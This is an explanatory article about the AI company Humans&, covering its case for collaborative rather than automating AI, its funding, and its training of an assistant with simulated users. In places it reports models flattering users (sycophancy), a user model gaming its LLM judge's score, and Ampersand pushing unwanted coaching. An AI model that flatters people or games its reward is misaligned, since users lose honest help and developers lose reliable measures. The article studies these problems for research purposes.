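# Humans&amp;: its case for AI that helps people work together instead of replacing them

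## The founders' argument before the launch, to the end of 2025

Humans& is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Eric Zelikman, who runs it, founded it in 2025 with Georges Harik, Andi Peng, Yuchen He and Noah Goodman. The company trains its own AI models and wants them to help people coordinate, remember and work together, with people still doing the work and making the decisions. It calls this human-centric AI. It argues against automation-first development, which measures AI by how much work it can complete without people.

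The founders had worked out much of their argument before the company had a product. It starts from an observation about how language models learn. Zelikman was well placed to make it because he had worked for years on the methods he came to find insufficient.

### Agents, rewards and jobs

A chatbot uses a language model (a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next) to reply to a person's message, then does nothing until the person types again. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often using software tools. An agent arranging a trip might search for flights, compare them with a calendar, fill in the booking form and try again if the form fails. Both can use the same language model, but an agent takes more steps between one human decision and the next. Much of the founders' disagreement with the rest of the industry is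 about how many steps there should be.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score, called the reward. Deciding what earns the reward is easy for arithmetic, because a program can compare the model's answer with the right one. It is nearly as easy for code, because developers can run the code against tests. It is very hard for a letter to an estranged brother, because the person who asked for the letter may like the draft at first but regret sending it a month later.

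The last pair of terms, substitute and complement, comes from economics. AI is a substitute for a worker when better or cheaper AI means that employers want less of that worker's time, and a complement when it makes the worker's time more valuable. Software that delivers finished translations to a publisher replaces translators' hours, while software that shows a translator how she rendered every recurring phrase in the last 400 pages helps her translate more in each hour. But the distinction isn't always clear, because a tool that makes workers more productive can also reduce how many of them employers need. If each translator gets through twice as many books, and publishers want no more books than before, half the translators lose their work even though a person still does every translation. So a company that designs its product around people may still not know how it will affect jobs.

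### STaR, Quiet-STaR and Grok

Zelikman's best-known research belongs to the easy end of that scale, where a program can check the answer. As a doctoral candidate at Stanford he worked on a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. Language models often do better on a hard problem when they write out their reasoning first, but teaching them to do so used to take large sets of worked solutions, which people had to write. *STaR* (2022) showed that a model could produce most of that material itself. The developers need a few worked examples to show the format, and a large set of questions with known answers. Then:

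1. The model writes out reasoning for each question and ends with an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the known one and keeps the reasoning if they match.
3. Where the answer was wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint, and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. The developers train the model on the reasoning that reached correct answers, from both attempts.
5. The improved model goes back to the questions, and the cycle repeats.

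*Generative Reward Models* (2024) gives the core of this in symbols, leaving out the hint. For a question *x* with known answer *y*, the model π produces reasoning *r* and an answer *ŷ*. The filter keeps the example only if *ŷ* = *y*. Training then minimises the average of −log π(*y*, *r* | *x*) over the remaining examples, which makes the model more likely to produce that reasoning and answer when given the question. The filter acts as a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, so the method is closely related to RL. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes its core idea as building a training set through sampling and verification.

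The gains were tiny by present standards. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that STaR raised the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model of the time, from 5.8% to 10.7%. The method also had limits that bear on what Zelikman argued later. A model has to start out better than chance, or there is nothing to keep, and GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not improve this way even in arithmetic. Where guessing often succeeds, as with yes-or-no questions, the filter lets through a lot of bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. *STaR* left open how to remove it. A successor, V-STaR, used the wrong solutions that STaR threw away and trained a second model to verify answers, for a gain of 4% to 17% according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits*. Its test problems were still mathematics and code.

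Quiet-STaR, which followed in 2024, depended less on questions and answers. The model learned to generate a short internal rationale alongside each token (a word or piece of a word) it predicted, so it could practice reasoning on ordinary text. TED AI, a conference that lists Zelikman as a speaker, credits Quiet-STaR with significant improvements on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

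Both methods are now dated, but the approach behind them was later applied to much larger models, including some that Zelikman worked on. By his account, he was an early employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he started and scaled up RL for reasoning in the chatbot Grok 3 and built the agent RL infrastructure and recipe for Grok 4. The Grok 4 work put automation first, so it makes him credible on what such training does, but it is much weaker evidence on whether his alternative works.

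### The No Priors interview

Zelikman set out the case for the new company in No Priors' *Humans&* (2025), a podcast episode of 9 October in which the investor Sarah Guo interviewed him. He began with a belief he had since at least partly given up. He had been drawn to AI by the amount of human talent that goes to waste, and he thought automation could solve this by freeing people to pursue what they care about and live up to their potential.

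The digest published with the episode attributes Zelikman's change of mind to realising how complex it is to understand human goals. It does not explain the steps in his reasoning, but they are easy to infer. Taking over a task helps someone only if the task was in the way of something they wanted more. A system that cannot tell which tasks those are may automate the part of the job the person liked. So Zelikman still aimed to free people's potential, but he no longer assumed that completing their tasks would achieve it.

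The interview mainly contrasts IQ with EQ, the emotional quotient. IQ here means the ability to solve problems, which the methods in the previous section have raised quickly. EQ means understanding what people feel and value, what they are trying to do with their lives, and how an action will look to them later. Zelikman complained that the industry trains models task by task, so they become strong where someone can verify the result and stay weak elsewhere. He saw problems even in verifiable areas such as coding, partly because a model can take in only so much text at once and partly because of what its training data happened to contain.

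Zelikman argues that models understand their users' goals poorly because developers treat a conversation as a set of single turns. Training then scores each reply on its own, ignoring its later effects. A model can score well by pleasing the user immediately, which leads to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and people do not come to trust an adviser like that. The letter to the brother is the sort of case he has in mind, because the draft is scored when the user reads it, weeks before the result that matters.

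He acknowledged that this is hard to fix. Data on how people and AI systems interact over long periods are scarce, and he compared collecting them to studying a slowly progressing disease, where researchers wait years to learn whether a treatment helped. The company's answer, long-horizon RL with simulated people, came in 2026.

Zelikman's other explanation on No Priors is memory, which he thinks AI developers have underinvested in. When a model forgets each conversation, users have to keep repeating the same background, and the model can't learn over months what they care about. He wants models that try to get to know each user and that take things like an upcoming event into account without a reminder.

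Zelikman also defended keeping people in the loop, meaning that a person continues to supervise, correct and contribute while the AI works. He described an industry trend towards removing people for the sake of efficiency and argued that this is a mistake even if efficiency is the goal, because people save effort by catching errors before they spread. He argued that people also keep the work in line with human values, and he expects people and AI together to be capable of more than AI alone. He writes on his personal site that he believes in models that "understand and empower people, instead of replacing or automating them away".

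### What follows from checkable answers

The founders argue, roughly, that the methods that made models good at reasoning do not by themselves teach a model what a person wants. In their view, those methods depend on someone being able to check the answer, and nobody can check, at the moment a model replies, whether it has understood what the person wants.

This is clearly true of STaR. Its answer key contains nothing about the people who might ask the questions, so a model could get a perfect score without learning anything about any user.

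A developer could replace the answer key with people's recorded choices between two replies, a kind of rating AI companies have used to train chatbots for years. But the limit that *STaR* reported applies here too. A model that picks one of two replies at random agrees with the person half the time, so the filter would keep a lot of bad reasoning about why the person preferred it. Such a choice also records what someone liked on first reading, which is the signal Zelikman blames for sycophancy. I think the inference still holds in a narrower form, which is that signals about what people want exist but carry little information and come too early.

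Other parts of the argument are still conjecture, including the idea that a model can gain IQ without gaining EQ. Language models learn from text full of people explaining what they want and why, and practice at reasoning might help them use that knowledge. Someone could test this by comparing how well a model predicts what real users were trying to achieve before and after RL on checkable problems. The episode's digest includes no such comparison. It also gives no scale for EQ, and without one the term refers only loosely to whatever current models lack.

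A harder problem is that the interview contains two diagnoses that call for different remedies. Suppose an assistant fills a user's week with meetings and the user has a wedding on Thursday. If the assistant had no record of the wedding, a decent store of notes would solve the problem without new training, and any rival could add one. If it had the date and booked the meetings anyway, the fault lies in the priorities it learned in training, and the founders have a case for building their own models. Both failures probably happen. The need for this company depends heavily on how often each one does, which the founders' pre-launch argument leaves open.

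The claim about a higher ceiling is strongest where the person knows things the machine cannot learn elsewhere, especially their own goals. It is weaker for catching errors in code or mathematics, because automatic tests already do much of that with little effort, and a person's share of the useful corrections will probably shrink as models improve.

### The other founders and the plan

The other four founders' backgrounds fit the pitch to varying degrees. Harik was Google's seventh employee and played a key role in building its original advertising systems, according to eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*. Advertising illustrates Zelikman's problem well, because clicks are plentiful and instant but a poor record of what people want in the long run. Harik also co-wrote Quiet-STaR, as the investment firm Felicis noted when it announced its stake.

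Goodman is a professor of psychology and computer science at Stanford and was one of Zelikman's two doctoral advisers. Peng came from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, where she worked on post-training and the reinforcement of behaviour, according to MEXC's *AI company Humans is in talks to raise $1 billion* (2025), which relays a report by Forbes. Post-training is the stage after a model first learns from text, when developers shape how it behaves towards users. The founders want to change this stage most. Peng's criticism of Anthropic's emphasis on autonomous work became public with the launch. Yuchen He, like Zelikman, came from xAI and helped build Grok, according to eWeek and Futurism.

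According to the same Forbes report, of 31 October 2025, Humans& was still seeking its first large investment and had disclosed no product plans. The company said it would develop a new way of training models to memorise individual preferences and respond to them, and it expected this to need more computing power than the usual methods.

That outline, like most of the October interview, is about one person and one assistant. Zelikman did speak of collaboration on fundamental human problems, but his arguments about memory, trust and goals all concern an individual user. The investors put more emphasis on groups. Scale Venture Partners, which backed the founders before they had an office, wrote about progress that comes when people understand and trust one another, and Felicis described an AI "built for groups of people". Groups are harder to serve because their members want different and sometimes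 incompatible things. Even a model that understood every member perfectly would need some way to decide whose goals to serve.

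## The January 2026 launch and its contrast with automation

When Humans& launched publicly on 20 January 2026, its pitch shifted to focus on groups. *Humans& Raises $480 Million Seed Funding At $4.48 Billion Valuation* (Chowdhry, 2026) relayed the company's announcement that it wanted to design AI around how people connect and work together. The company described what it would build both as "connective tissue" that makes collaboration between people and intelligent systems smoother and as an orchestrator that would coordinate workflows "rather than trying to be the sole actor". These images differ more than they seem to, because connective tissue holds organs together without doing their work, whereas a software orchestrator assigns tasks and tracks which are finished.

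F4 Fund's profile of the company lists four research aims: long-horizon RL, multi-agent RL, memory and user understanding. Long-horizon RL bases the reward on results many steps later, which is aimed at the fault Zelikman had found in training on single replies. In October he had also talked about memory and understanding users. Multi-agent RL, which involves several participants (AI systems or simulated people) in training, is the aim most clearly related to groups.

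None of the four settles whose goals a model should serve when people disagree. An early employee offered part of an answer in *On joining humans&* (2026), a personal post that does not necessarily represent the company's views. The employee wrote that properly trained AI could guide a discussion as an uninterested third party, combine information from thousands of people, and help an organisation find out who knows what. But neutrality is hard to specify. In a dispute between an employer and 300 staff, a mediator that gives each side equal weight will reach a different settlement from one that gives each person equal weight.

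### The money

Although it had no product to show, Humans& announced a $480 million seed round, usually a company's first substantial investment, at a valuation of $4.48 billion. The investment firm SV Angel and co-founder Harik led the round, and other investors included Nvidia, Jeff Bezos, GV and Felicis.

Other reports give slightly different figures. Bowden (2026), in *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation*, gives the valuation as $4.48 billion in the text, so the headline is probably a slip. In March the company's law firm, Goodwin (2026), put the round at over $500 million and the valuation at about $4.5 billion. The company's own figures, $480 million and $4.48 billion, differ by exactly $4 billion, which suggests that investors valued the company at $4 billion before their investment and that the published valuation includes it. If so, they bought about 10.7%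 of the company. Another $20 million or so on the same terms would roughly produce Goodwin's figures, though Goodwin does not explain the difference.

The sum reflects how much investors would stake on these founders, but it is weak evidence that the founders are right. GV belongs to Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind, so at least one backer has invested in both approaches. During launch week, eWeek wrote that without a working product it was hard to picture how the company's AI would differ from existing AI.

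### A value, a market and a method

The pitch combines three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The first is the value that AI should not replace workers. TelecomLive's *An AI startup says it wants to empower workers, not replace them* reproduces the opening of the New York Times article on the launch, which describes Peng's time at Anthropic. She had belonged to a team that tried to make sure the company's technology did not lie to people or damage their mental health. She came to see a larger problem, which was that Anthropic, like many other AI companies, was trying to build technology that would, in the reporter's words, "systematically replace people in the workforce".

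*On joining humans&* has a softer version, in which AI should "enhance and augment human agency whenever possible, instead of displacing it". Its author accepts that AI working without supervision may be fine, even desirable, when somebody can specify the task perfectly. But people often don't know what they want at the start of a project and find out by working on it. The author also thinks people get a great deal of meaning from controlling their lives. No benchmark could refute that view, but anyone who holds it is committed to wanting people involved even if a later model did the work better alone.

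Someone who made only the market claim, that AI can add most by helping people work together, would change course at that point. The investors pressed this claim hard, which shows how the company sold the idea. Scale Venture Partners' *Announcing our investment in humans&* describes AI "not just as a tool for automation" and repeats the phrase about connective tissue.

Snorkel AI's *Collaborative Gym* provides better evidence. It presents a framework for testing agents that can exchange messages with a person while both work, without waiting for turns. Real users judged the results on travel planning, writing the related-work section of a paper, and analysing tables. The best collaborative agents consistently beat fully autonomous ones, though people may think better of a plan they helped make. This supports keeping a person involved, at least on tasks where that person's preferences matter.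 It is weaker evidence for the bigger bet that AI can help people work with one another.

The technical claim is that scaling up current training will not produce AI of this kind. *On joining humans&* argues that most training assumes a well-specified correct answer, and that RL is so good at maximising an objective that it usually damages whatever the developers forgot to include. It recommends colleagues' essays, including Goodman's *Interdependence as the objective*. In machine learning, an objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, so the title amounts to a proposal to change what models learn to do. Felicis made a similar diagnosis for investors, describing models as "caught in short-term learning loops".

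Peng also co-wrote a paper on this problem, *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers write that evaluations of agents still centre on completing a task in one shot, although many real problems are iterative and collaborative. That is a good reason to build new tests, but it is weaker support for the technical claim, because models have often picked up abilities that nobody measured. According to the Snorkel AI discussion, current models fall short in communication and in awareness of the situation around them, which fits the claim better. But more of the same training may fix these weaknesses, and if it doesn't, Anthropic or Google can change their training rewards too, so even if the technical claim is entirely correct, it could give Humans& only a head start.

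### How Anthropic describes itself

Peng's account of Anthropic comes from a former employee who co-founded a competitor. Anthropic's own public statements are less uniform. Five days before the launch, *Worried about AI taking your job* (Goldman, 2026) covered the latest edition of the company's Economic Index, a research series on how people use AI. Goldman concluded from it that the fate of jobs was more complicated than AI agents and robots simply replacing people.

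Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and leads its team, offers the best evidence for Peng's side and also good evidence against it. In a spring 2026 Platformer interview, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny said that Claude Code had written all of its own code for over six months. Eighteen months earlier, it could run for perhaps 30 seconds before going wrong. Now Cherny had hundreds and sometimes thousands of agents working every night, for 5, 10 or 20 hours at a stretch. Cherny also said that the job title "software engineer" might start to disappear by the end of the year.

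Cherny expected 100 times as many people to be writing code, or using agents to write it, within three years. He thought some companies would need fewer engineers for the same work, while others would hire more because each engineer could do more. His own team was hiring as fast as it could. He also qualified his best-known remark, that coding was "solved". He said this was true of the fairly simple codebases he worked on, but the models still made mistakes in the large, complicated ones at customers such as NASA.

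Two details from the interview complicate the contrast with Humans&. New staff at Anthropic ask Claude how to contribute to the codebase, how to file an expense receipt and when the next company holiday is. A general-purpose model was therefore already passing knowledge around an organisation, which is part of what Humans& proposed to do. But it did so partly by sparing people the need to ask a colleague, which a company that wants to strengthen relationships at work might count as a loss. Cherny, meanwhile, had automated the gathering of feedback but preferred to answer users on social media himself, because talking to them was his favourite part of the job. This supports Zelikman's case, as an example of a task that a person does not want a machine to take.

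The heads of the laboratories have changed their positions too. Newport reports in *Why isn't AI taking our jobs* that Sam Altman of OpenAI was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was by then saying that AI would replace large parts of existing jobs and change what employees do, but not replace the jobs themselves. Yet OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, the goal in its charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

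The label "automation-first" is fair if it means measuring AI by how much work it can complete without people. OpenAI's definition is nearly the same, and Cherny's signs of progress are hours of unsupervised running and the share of code that no person typed. But the label is unfair if it implies that everyone at these companies expects or wants fewer people in work. Cherny's forecast and the work Peng did while she was there are evidence against that. The forecast doesn't rebut her main complaint, though, because a company can expect plenty of jobs and still direct its research at removing people from tasks, leaving employers and workers to find out what the new jobs are. Cherny himself said that if the trend continues far enough, the idea of jobs could stop making sense.

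### What counts as pro-worker

Whether a technology keeps people involved in the work is a poor guide to whether it is good for them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". In their account, expertise earns a high wage when valuable work requires it and few people have it. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep travellers from colliding, but guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, mainly because almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days.

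They sort technologies into five types by what happens to that value, and most of their examples come from electrical work.

| Type of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down, since more output can lower prices | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down, for the same reason | Ambiguous |
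| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, possibly down for those already expert | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre optics, which need new installation skills | Up | Yes |

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One uses cameras and sensors to direct an untrained person through each repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. Another suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who can then take on harder faults. The third helps mechanics learn to maintain spacecraft, which is new work that hardly anyone is qualified to do yet. People do the physical work in all three cases, but in the first their wages fall because airlines no longer need to pay for the training.

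This is awkward for any company that promises to keep people involved. Humans& says that people will keep making the decisions and doing the work. That would rule out the screwdriver tool but not the second tool, which could still hurt senior mechanics by letting novices compete with them. A model that spreads specialist knowledge through an organisation could hurt the organisation's specialists in much the same way.

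The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, thinks the definition conflicts with itself, because expanding what workers can do makes expertise more common, and expertise commands a high price only when it is scarce. He points out that education also levels expertise, yet nobody calls universal literacy bad for workers because it ended the premium earned by the few who could already read. He also doubts that anyone can predict which technologies will end up in which category. Acemoglu and colleagues partly concede this, since they say most real technologies mix several types. Gans is probably right that the scheme cannot be used to certify a product in advance, but once people are using the product, the scheme is still useful for asking whose knowledge has lost market value.

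### Why firms might not buy it

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms may not want such tools even if they make workers more productive. The first concerns the firms' own profits. Some workers earn rents, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere, because the firm depends on what they know. Suppose a firm takes in $100 million a year and pays $60 million to workers who could earn only $40 million in other jobs, leaving $40 million for its owners. It then installs a system that makes those workers easy to replace but does the job a little worse. Revenue falls to $90 million and wages to $40 million, so the owners keep $50 million, which is $10 million more than before, even though the firm has become less productive.

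Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The leading AI companies have built their skills and sales around automation for business customers, and pro-worker tools may take years of investment. Start-ups that build on those companies' platforms, or sell to them, have the same incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues, like Peng, also blame an ideology in computer science whose highest goal is to build machines that exceed all human abilities.

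There is little evidence that all this leads to a shortage of pro-worker tools. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdote. According to the Brookings text, market failures lead to "systematic underinvestment", but in the abstract of the NBER working paper, Acemoglu and colleagues write only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment". They mention the possibility that pro-worker tools are simply less profitable, but doubt it.

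Their case for collaboration also depends on AI being unreliable. They argue that an automatic system must be nearly flawless, whereas a stethoscope helps a doctor without being infallible. That was reasonable in February 2026, but the argument weakens as models improve, and Cherny's team had already handed its coding over to AI. The argument from human goals lasts longer, because a more reliable machine still has to find out what someone wants.

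The paper supports Humans&'s claim about the value of AI that helps people work together, though it arguably weakens the company's claim about the market for it. A market failure would explain why larger companies had left the field open, but it would also mean that many employers do not want what Humans& plans to sell.

### Coordination is somebody's job

The most serious objection to the pitch is that coordinating people is itself paid work. Project managers assign tasks and follow up on them, assistants coordinate calendars, and facilitators help divided committees reach decisions. An AI orchestrator that did these things well would automate the work of the people who do them now, even if it helped everyone else.

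Acemoglu and colleagues give an example of how easily this happens. A start-up developed Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for low-wage workers, with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It reads cleaners' work orders, prompts them through each task, explains how to remove a grease stain, and uses computer vision to check the finished job. Acemoglu and colleagues consider it potentially pro-worker because cleaners can do more with it. They also note that employers may save on training, monitoring and "managerial time and effort", so part of the gain comes from taking over some of the supervisor's work.

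The cleaners' position isn't secure either. Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses its Flex delivery drivers through a phone app, and Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology differs little from Empowerment Companion, the cleaners' assistant. But the assistant is meant to support workers' autonomy, while Amazon's app is meant to enforce central control. They do not know whether employers would eventually find it more profitable to use the assistant the way Amazon uses Flex.

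The best reply on the company's behalf is that most coordination is done by people trained for other work, such as engineers, nurses and teachers, who would be glad to have the time back. Acemoglu and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They note that Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them hours, but resisted AI, including through a strike in 2023, because it threatened the skill they sold. For an engineer, a tool that arranges meetings is like the word processor. Some coordination also doesn't happen at present, because no manager could consult 5,000 people and follow up on each answer. AI that made this possible would displace nobody and might create new work, such as deciding what to do with the answers.

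Managers may have other work to do. Cherny's manager had not coded for 15 years before joining the Claude Code team and now codes again. But this is one example from a team that was short of engineers, and a company with flat sales might prefer to employ fewer managers.

The reply works for people who coordinate as a minor part of their job, but it does little for an executive assistant, whose expertise the orchestrator would make cheap. Humans& cannot promise to replace no one while selling that tool to the assistant's employer. Its case is easier to make to customers who don't employ a coordinator, such as friends planning a trip, and later in 2026 it launched the chat assistant Boba for consumers.

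## Training with simulated people, 2026

In October 2025 Zelikman had compared the study of long relationships between people and AI to the study of a slow disease. Humans& avoided the wait by simulating the people. It built a user model, a model trained to behave as a person would in conversation, and called it Persimmon. It then used Persimmon to train its assistant model, Ampersand, whose version 0.1 came out on 20 October 2026. The method runs roughly as follows:

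1. Humans& trains Persimmon to act like people.
2. It places Ampersand in a long simulation with many Persimmons.
3. It scores Ampersand by what the simulated people achieve.
4. A training algorithm adjusts Ampersand towards the behaviour that scored well, and the cycle repeats.

The simulated people's results do the job that the answer key did in STaR.

Any chatbot will play a customer if asked, and most researchers have settled for that. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes role-playing language models as common to training with simulated users, whether the assistant was learning to ask clarifying questions or to teach. But developers have trained those models to be helpful, so the customers they play are unusually helpful, predictable and well organised. The alternative is to train a model to write the user's messages instead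 of the chatbot's, as Naous and colleagues did in 2025 with UserLM, using a large collection of real chats.

Humans& trained Ampersand from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters) made by the Chinese company Z.ai. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* dates the model's release to 14 August 2026, about two months before Ampersand's, and mentions a major round of post-training for agents. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* (2026) describes a model for complex coding and long-running agentic tasks that can take in a million tokens at once. Humans& objects to automation-first AI, yet it built on a model designed for long stretches of autonomous work. The choice is reasonable because the founders' complaint is mostly about post-training, and a million-token capacity is useful when a conversation lasts for months. But it complicates comparisons with rivals, because Ampersand's results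 combine what GLM-5.3 could already do with what the simulations added. Running the original GLM-5.3 through the same tests would separate the two.

### Scoring months instead of replies

Long-horizon RL replaces the score for one reply with a sum, called the return:

G = Σ γ^t r_t

Here *t* is the turn number, starting from 0 for the reply the model is about to give, and *r_t* is the reward at turn *t*. Σ means the sum over all turns. The discount γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. At γ = 0, only the reward for the immediate reply counts, which is the kind of training Zelikman objected to. At γ = 1, a reward next month counts as much as one now.

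Suppose someone asks an assistant to plan a career change. The assistant can produce a plan right away or first ask what the person disliked about their old job. The numbers below are invented.

| | Reward now | Reward on each of four later turns | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.99 |
| Ask first | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.96 |

Under single-reply scoring, the instant plan scores higher than the question, 0.8 against 0.3. Under long-horizon scoring with a discount factor γ of 1, the question scores higher, 3.1 against 1.6. The switch happens at a γ of about 0.52, so a developer can claim to reward later results and still discount them too steeply to change the model's behaviour. Over months, γ has to be very close to 1, because even at 0.99 per turn, a reward 300 turns away counts for only about 5% of its value.

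A high γ makes it hard to tell what led to a good result in March, which may depend on any of several hundred messages since January, or on luck. In a simulation, unlike with a real user, a developer can go back to the same Tuesday, have the assistant send a different message and run the following weeks again. The average difference in results over many runs estimates how much better or worse the new message was.

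The example also assumes that the person gives a useful answer. At γ = 1, asking first scores higher only if each later turn earns more than 0.325. If people just tell the assistant to choose, and the later turns earn 0.3 each, the total is 1.5, which is less than the instant plan earns. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that in tests of AI companions, an over-cooperative simulated user lets a system score simply by asking a lot of questions. It proposes a ladder of five gates, so that the simulated user reveals more only when the companion's behaviour has made that plausible. An assistant trained without a similar safeguard could learn to ask people too many questions.

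### Groups, and when to stay quiet

Nearly every user message in a one-to-one chat calls for a reply, but most messages in a group chat are meant for somebody else. An assistant that answered all of them would write half the conversation. RL can only teach a model to choose among the actions its developers allow. If all of those actions are messages, the model can learn to pick the least annoying interruption but not to stay quiet. Developers therefore have to make staying quiet an action too, with its own return.

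Scoring single replies works badly for silence because there is no text to rate. Long-horizon scoring can credit the assistant for staying quiet while two friends settle the date between themselves. But a model that never spoke would also get credit for everything people managed without it. A fair reward would subtract what the same group achieves with no assistant present, a baseline that can also be measured in simulation but is mostly unavailable in real life.

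Multi-agent RL also requires developers to decide how much each person's results count. Suppose one plan for a shared flat gives three flatmates outcomes of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, while another gives each of them 0.6. The first plan is better by total outcome, 1.9 against 1.8, but the second is better for the worst-off flatmate, 0.6 against 0.1. These two measures may disagree less over a longer horizon, because the flatmate who lost out might stop washing up and make everyone's later results worse. Training will include this effect only if the simulated flatmate can hold a grudge.

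### Ampersand's results

Humans& tested Ampersand in simulations much like those used to train it. The simulations lasted several months, and the company measured how much progress users made towards their goals with Ampersand, with Anthropic's Claude Fable and with other models. This measure suits the company's argument because it tracks the person's progress rather than the model's performance, but it is also very close to what Ampersand's training rewarded. Ampersand had been trained with simulated people from the same developer, and the other models presumably had not. A good score is therefore evidence that the training worked as designed, but much weaker evidence that real people would make more progress with Ampersand over the same period.

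On a separate test called Teamwork, Ampersand scored lower than Claude Fable. This is worse for Humans& than a lower coding score would be, because its January pitch was about groups. Fable may simply have been the stronger model to begin with. But that explanation is also awkward for the founders, who had argued that IQ does not bring EQ with it, because it would mean that a large enough lead in IQ can make up for a lack of EQ.

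Ampersand also coaches people who do not want coaching. Someone who mentions a bad week at the gym may want sympathy but get a training plan. The reward is a plausible cause. If the score depends on progress, a push that helps one user in five can still raise the score if the other four tolerate it. Real users may not tolerate it, and whether simulated users do depends on how they were made.

### Real users are harder work

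The research on this point is fairly consistent, and it should worry anyone who trains on simulated people. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took 1,000 real conversations in which someone spent at least four turns on a single task with a chatbot, such as writing a résumé or planning a trip. They summarised each task, gave it to a simulated user and let that user talk to GPT-4o-mini. Then they compared the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions, from the feedback users gave to the number of grammatical errors. They tried seven simulators: UserLM, and three general models that played either "a human user" or a persona tailored to the task. Some of the differences are large:

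| Who wrote the user's messages | Turns per conversation | User's words per conversation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.01 | 150 | 9.17 |
| UserLM | 7.43 | 90 | 10.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 7.01 | 418 | 2.06 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 4.32 | 309 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 5.03 | 659 | 9.91 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored persona | 7.01 | 2,102 | 6.52 |

When GPT-5.2 played a user with a tailored persona, it wrote 14 times as much as the real users. Simulated users also gave much more positive feedback, expressed joy more often and volunteered more about their relationships and plans. A real person who wants help with an email tends to type a line or two, and the chatbot has to infer the rest. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are.

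UserLM came closest to real people in how much it wrote, which gives some support to Humans&'s decision to train a dedicated user model. But GPT-5.2 with a generic persona was closer on errors, and UserLM was still too terse, with a far narrower vocabulary than real users. UserLM also had an advantage, because some of the test conversations came from the collection it was trained on.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) is stronger evidence, because it put real people through an entire standard test. In the test, τ-bench, an AI agent deals with airline and retail customers. The study compared 31 simulators with 451 participants across 165 tasks. The simulators lacked real frustration or ambiguity, which created an "easy mode" where agents succeeded more often than they did with people. The simulated customers also consistently rated the agents more favourably.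 Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models did not reliably simulate customers more faithfully. That again supports building a model specifically to simulate users, since waiting for better general models may not help much.

For training, the size of the gap between simulated and real people matters less than whether an assistant can exploit it. An assistant trained only with patient simulated people is never penalised for trying their patience. There is some evidence that better simulated people help. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), Chopra, Ghate and colleagues used a program that generates varied personas for customer-service tasks. Agents trained with those personas coped better with difficult and unfamiliar behaviour, and their task success was 17% higher than that of agents trained on existing simulated interactions. Whether such gains carry over to real users is a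 separate question. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* described itself in May 2026 as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects a trained assistant's work with people, so developers had until then been choosing simulators largely without such evidence.

### How to score a simulated person

Humans& uses a Multi-User Turing Test, in which its own judge tries to tell the model from a person over eight turns. A score of 50% means the judge cannot tell them apart. The original Persimmon scored 18%. Persimmon Ultra scored 48%, the highest in a family that also includes Persimmon Pro. If the judge is choosing between one real and one simulated conversation, it was right 82% of the time with the original Persimmon and 52% with Ultra.

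That is a big improvement, but it depends on the judge. A weak judge would give even a mediocre simulator 50%. The problem gets worse if developers train against an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that RL with such a judge taught their user model to game the score, though using detectors during training reduced this. Encouragingly, their trained user model scored 93.2 on τ-bench for how closely its reactions matched people's, compared with 93.5 for real users.

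Percentages from different tests are also not comparable. Human annotators who rated conversations as human or not judged Chopra and colleagues' simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, and real people only slightly more often. The target on such a test is the rate for real people, and 50% has no special meaning, so the 80.4% can't be read as a better result than 48%.

Eight turns is also very short compared with several months. Suppose a simulated person has a 1% chance at each turn of doing something no real person would do, like forgetting a divorce. The chance of at least one such slip is about 8% over eight turns and about 95% over 300. These slips could ruin a long simulation while barely affecting the results of the Turing test.

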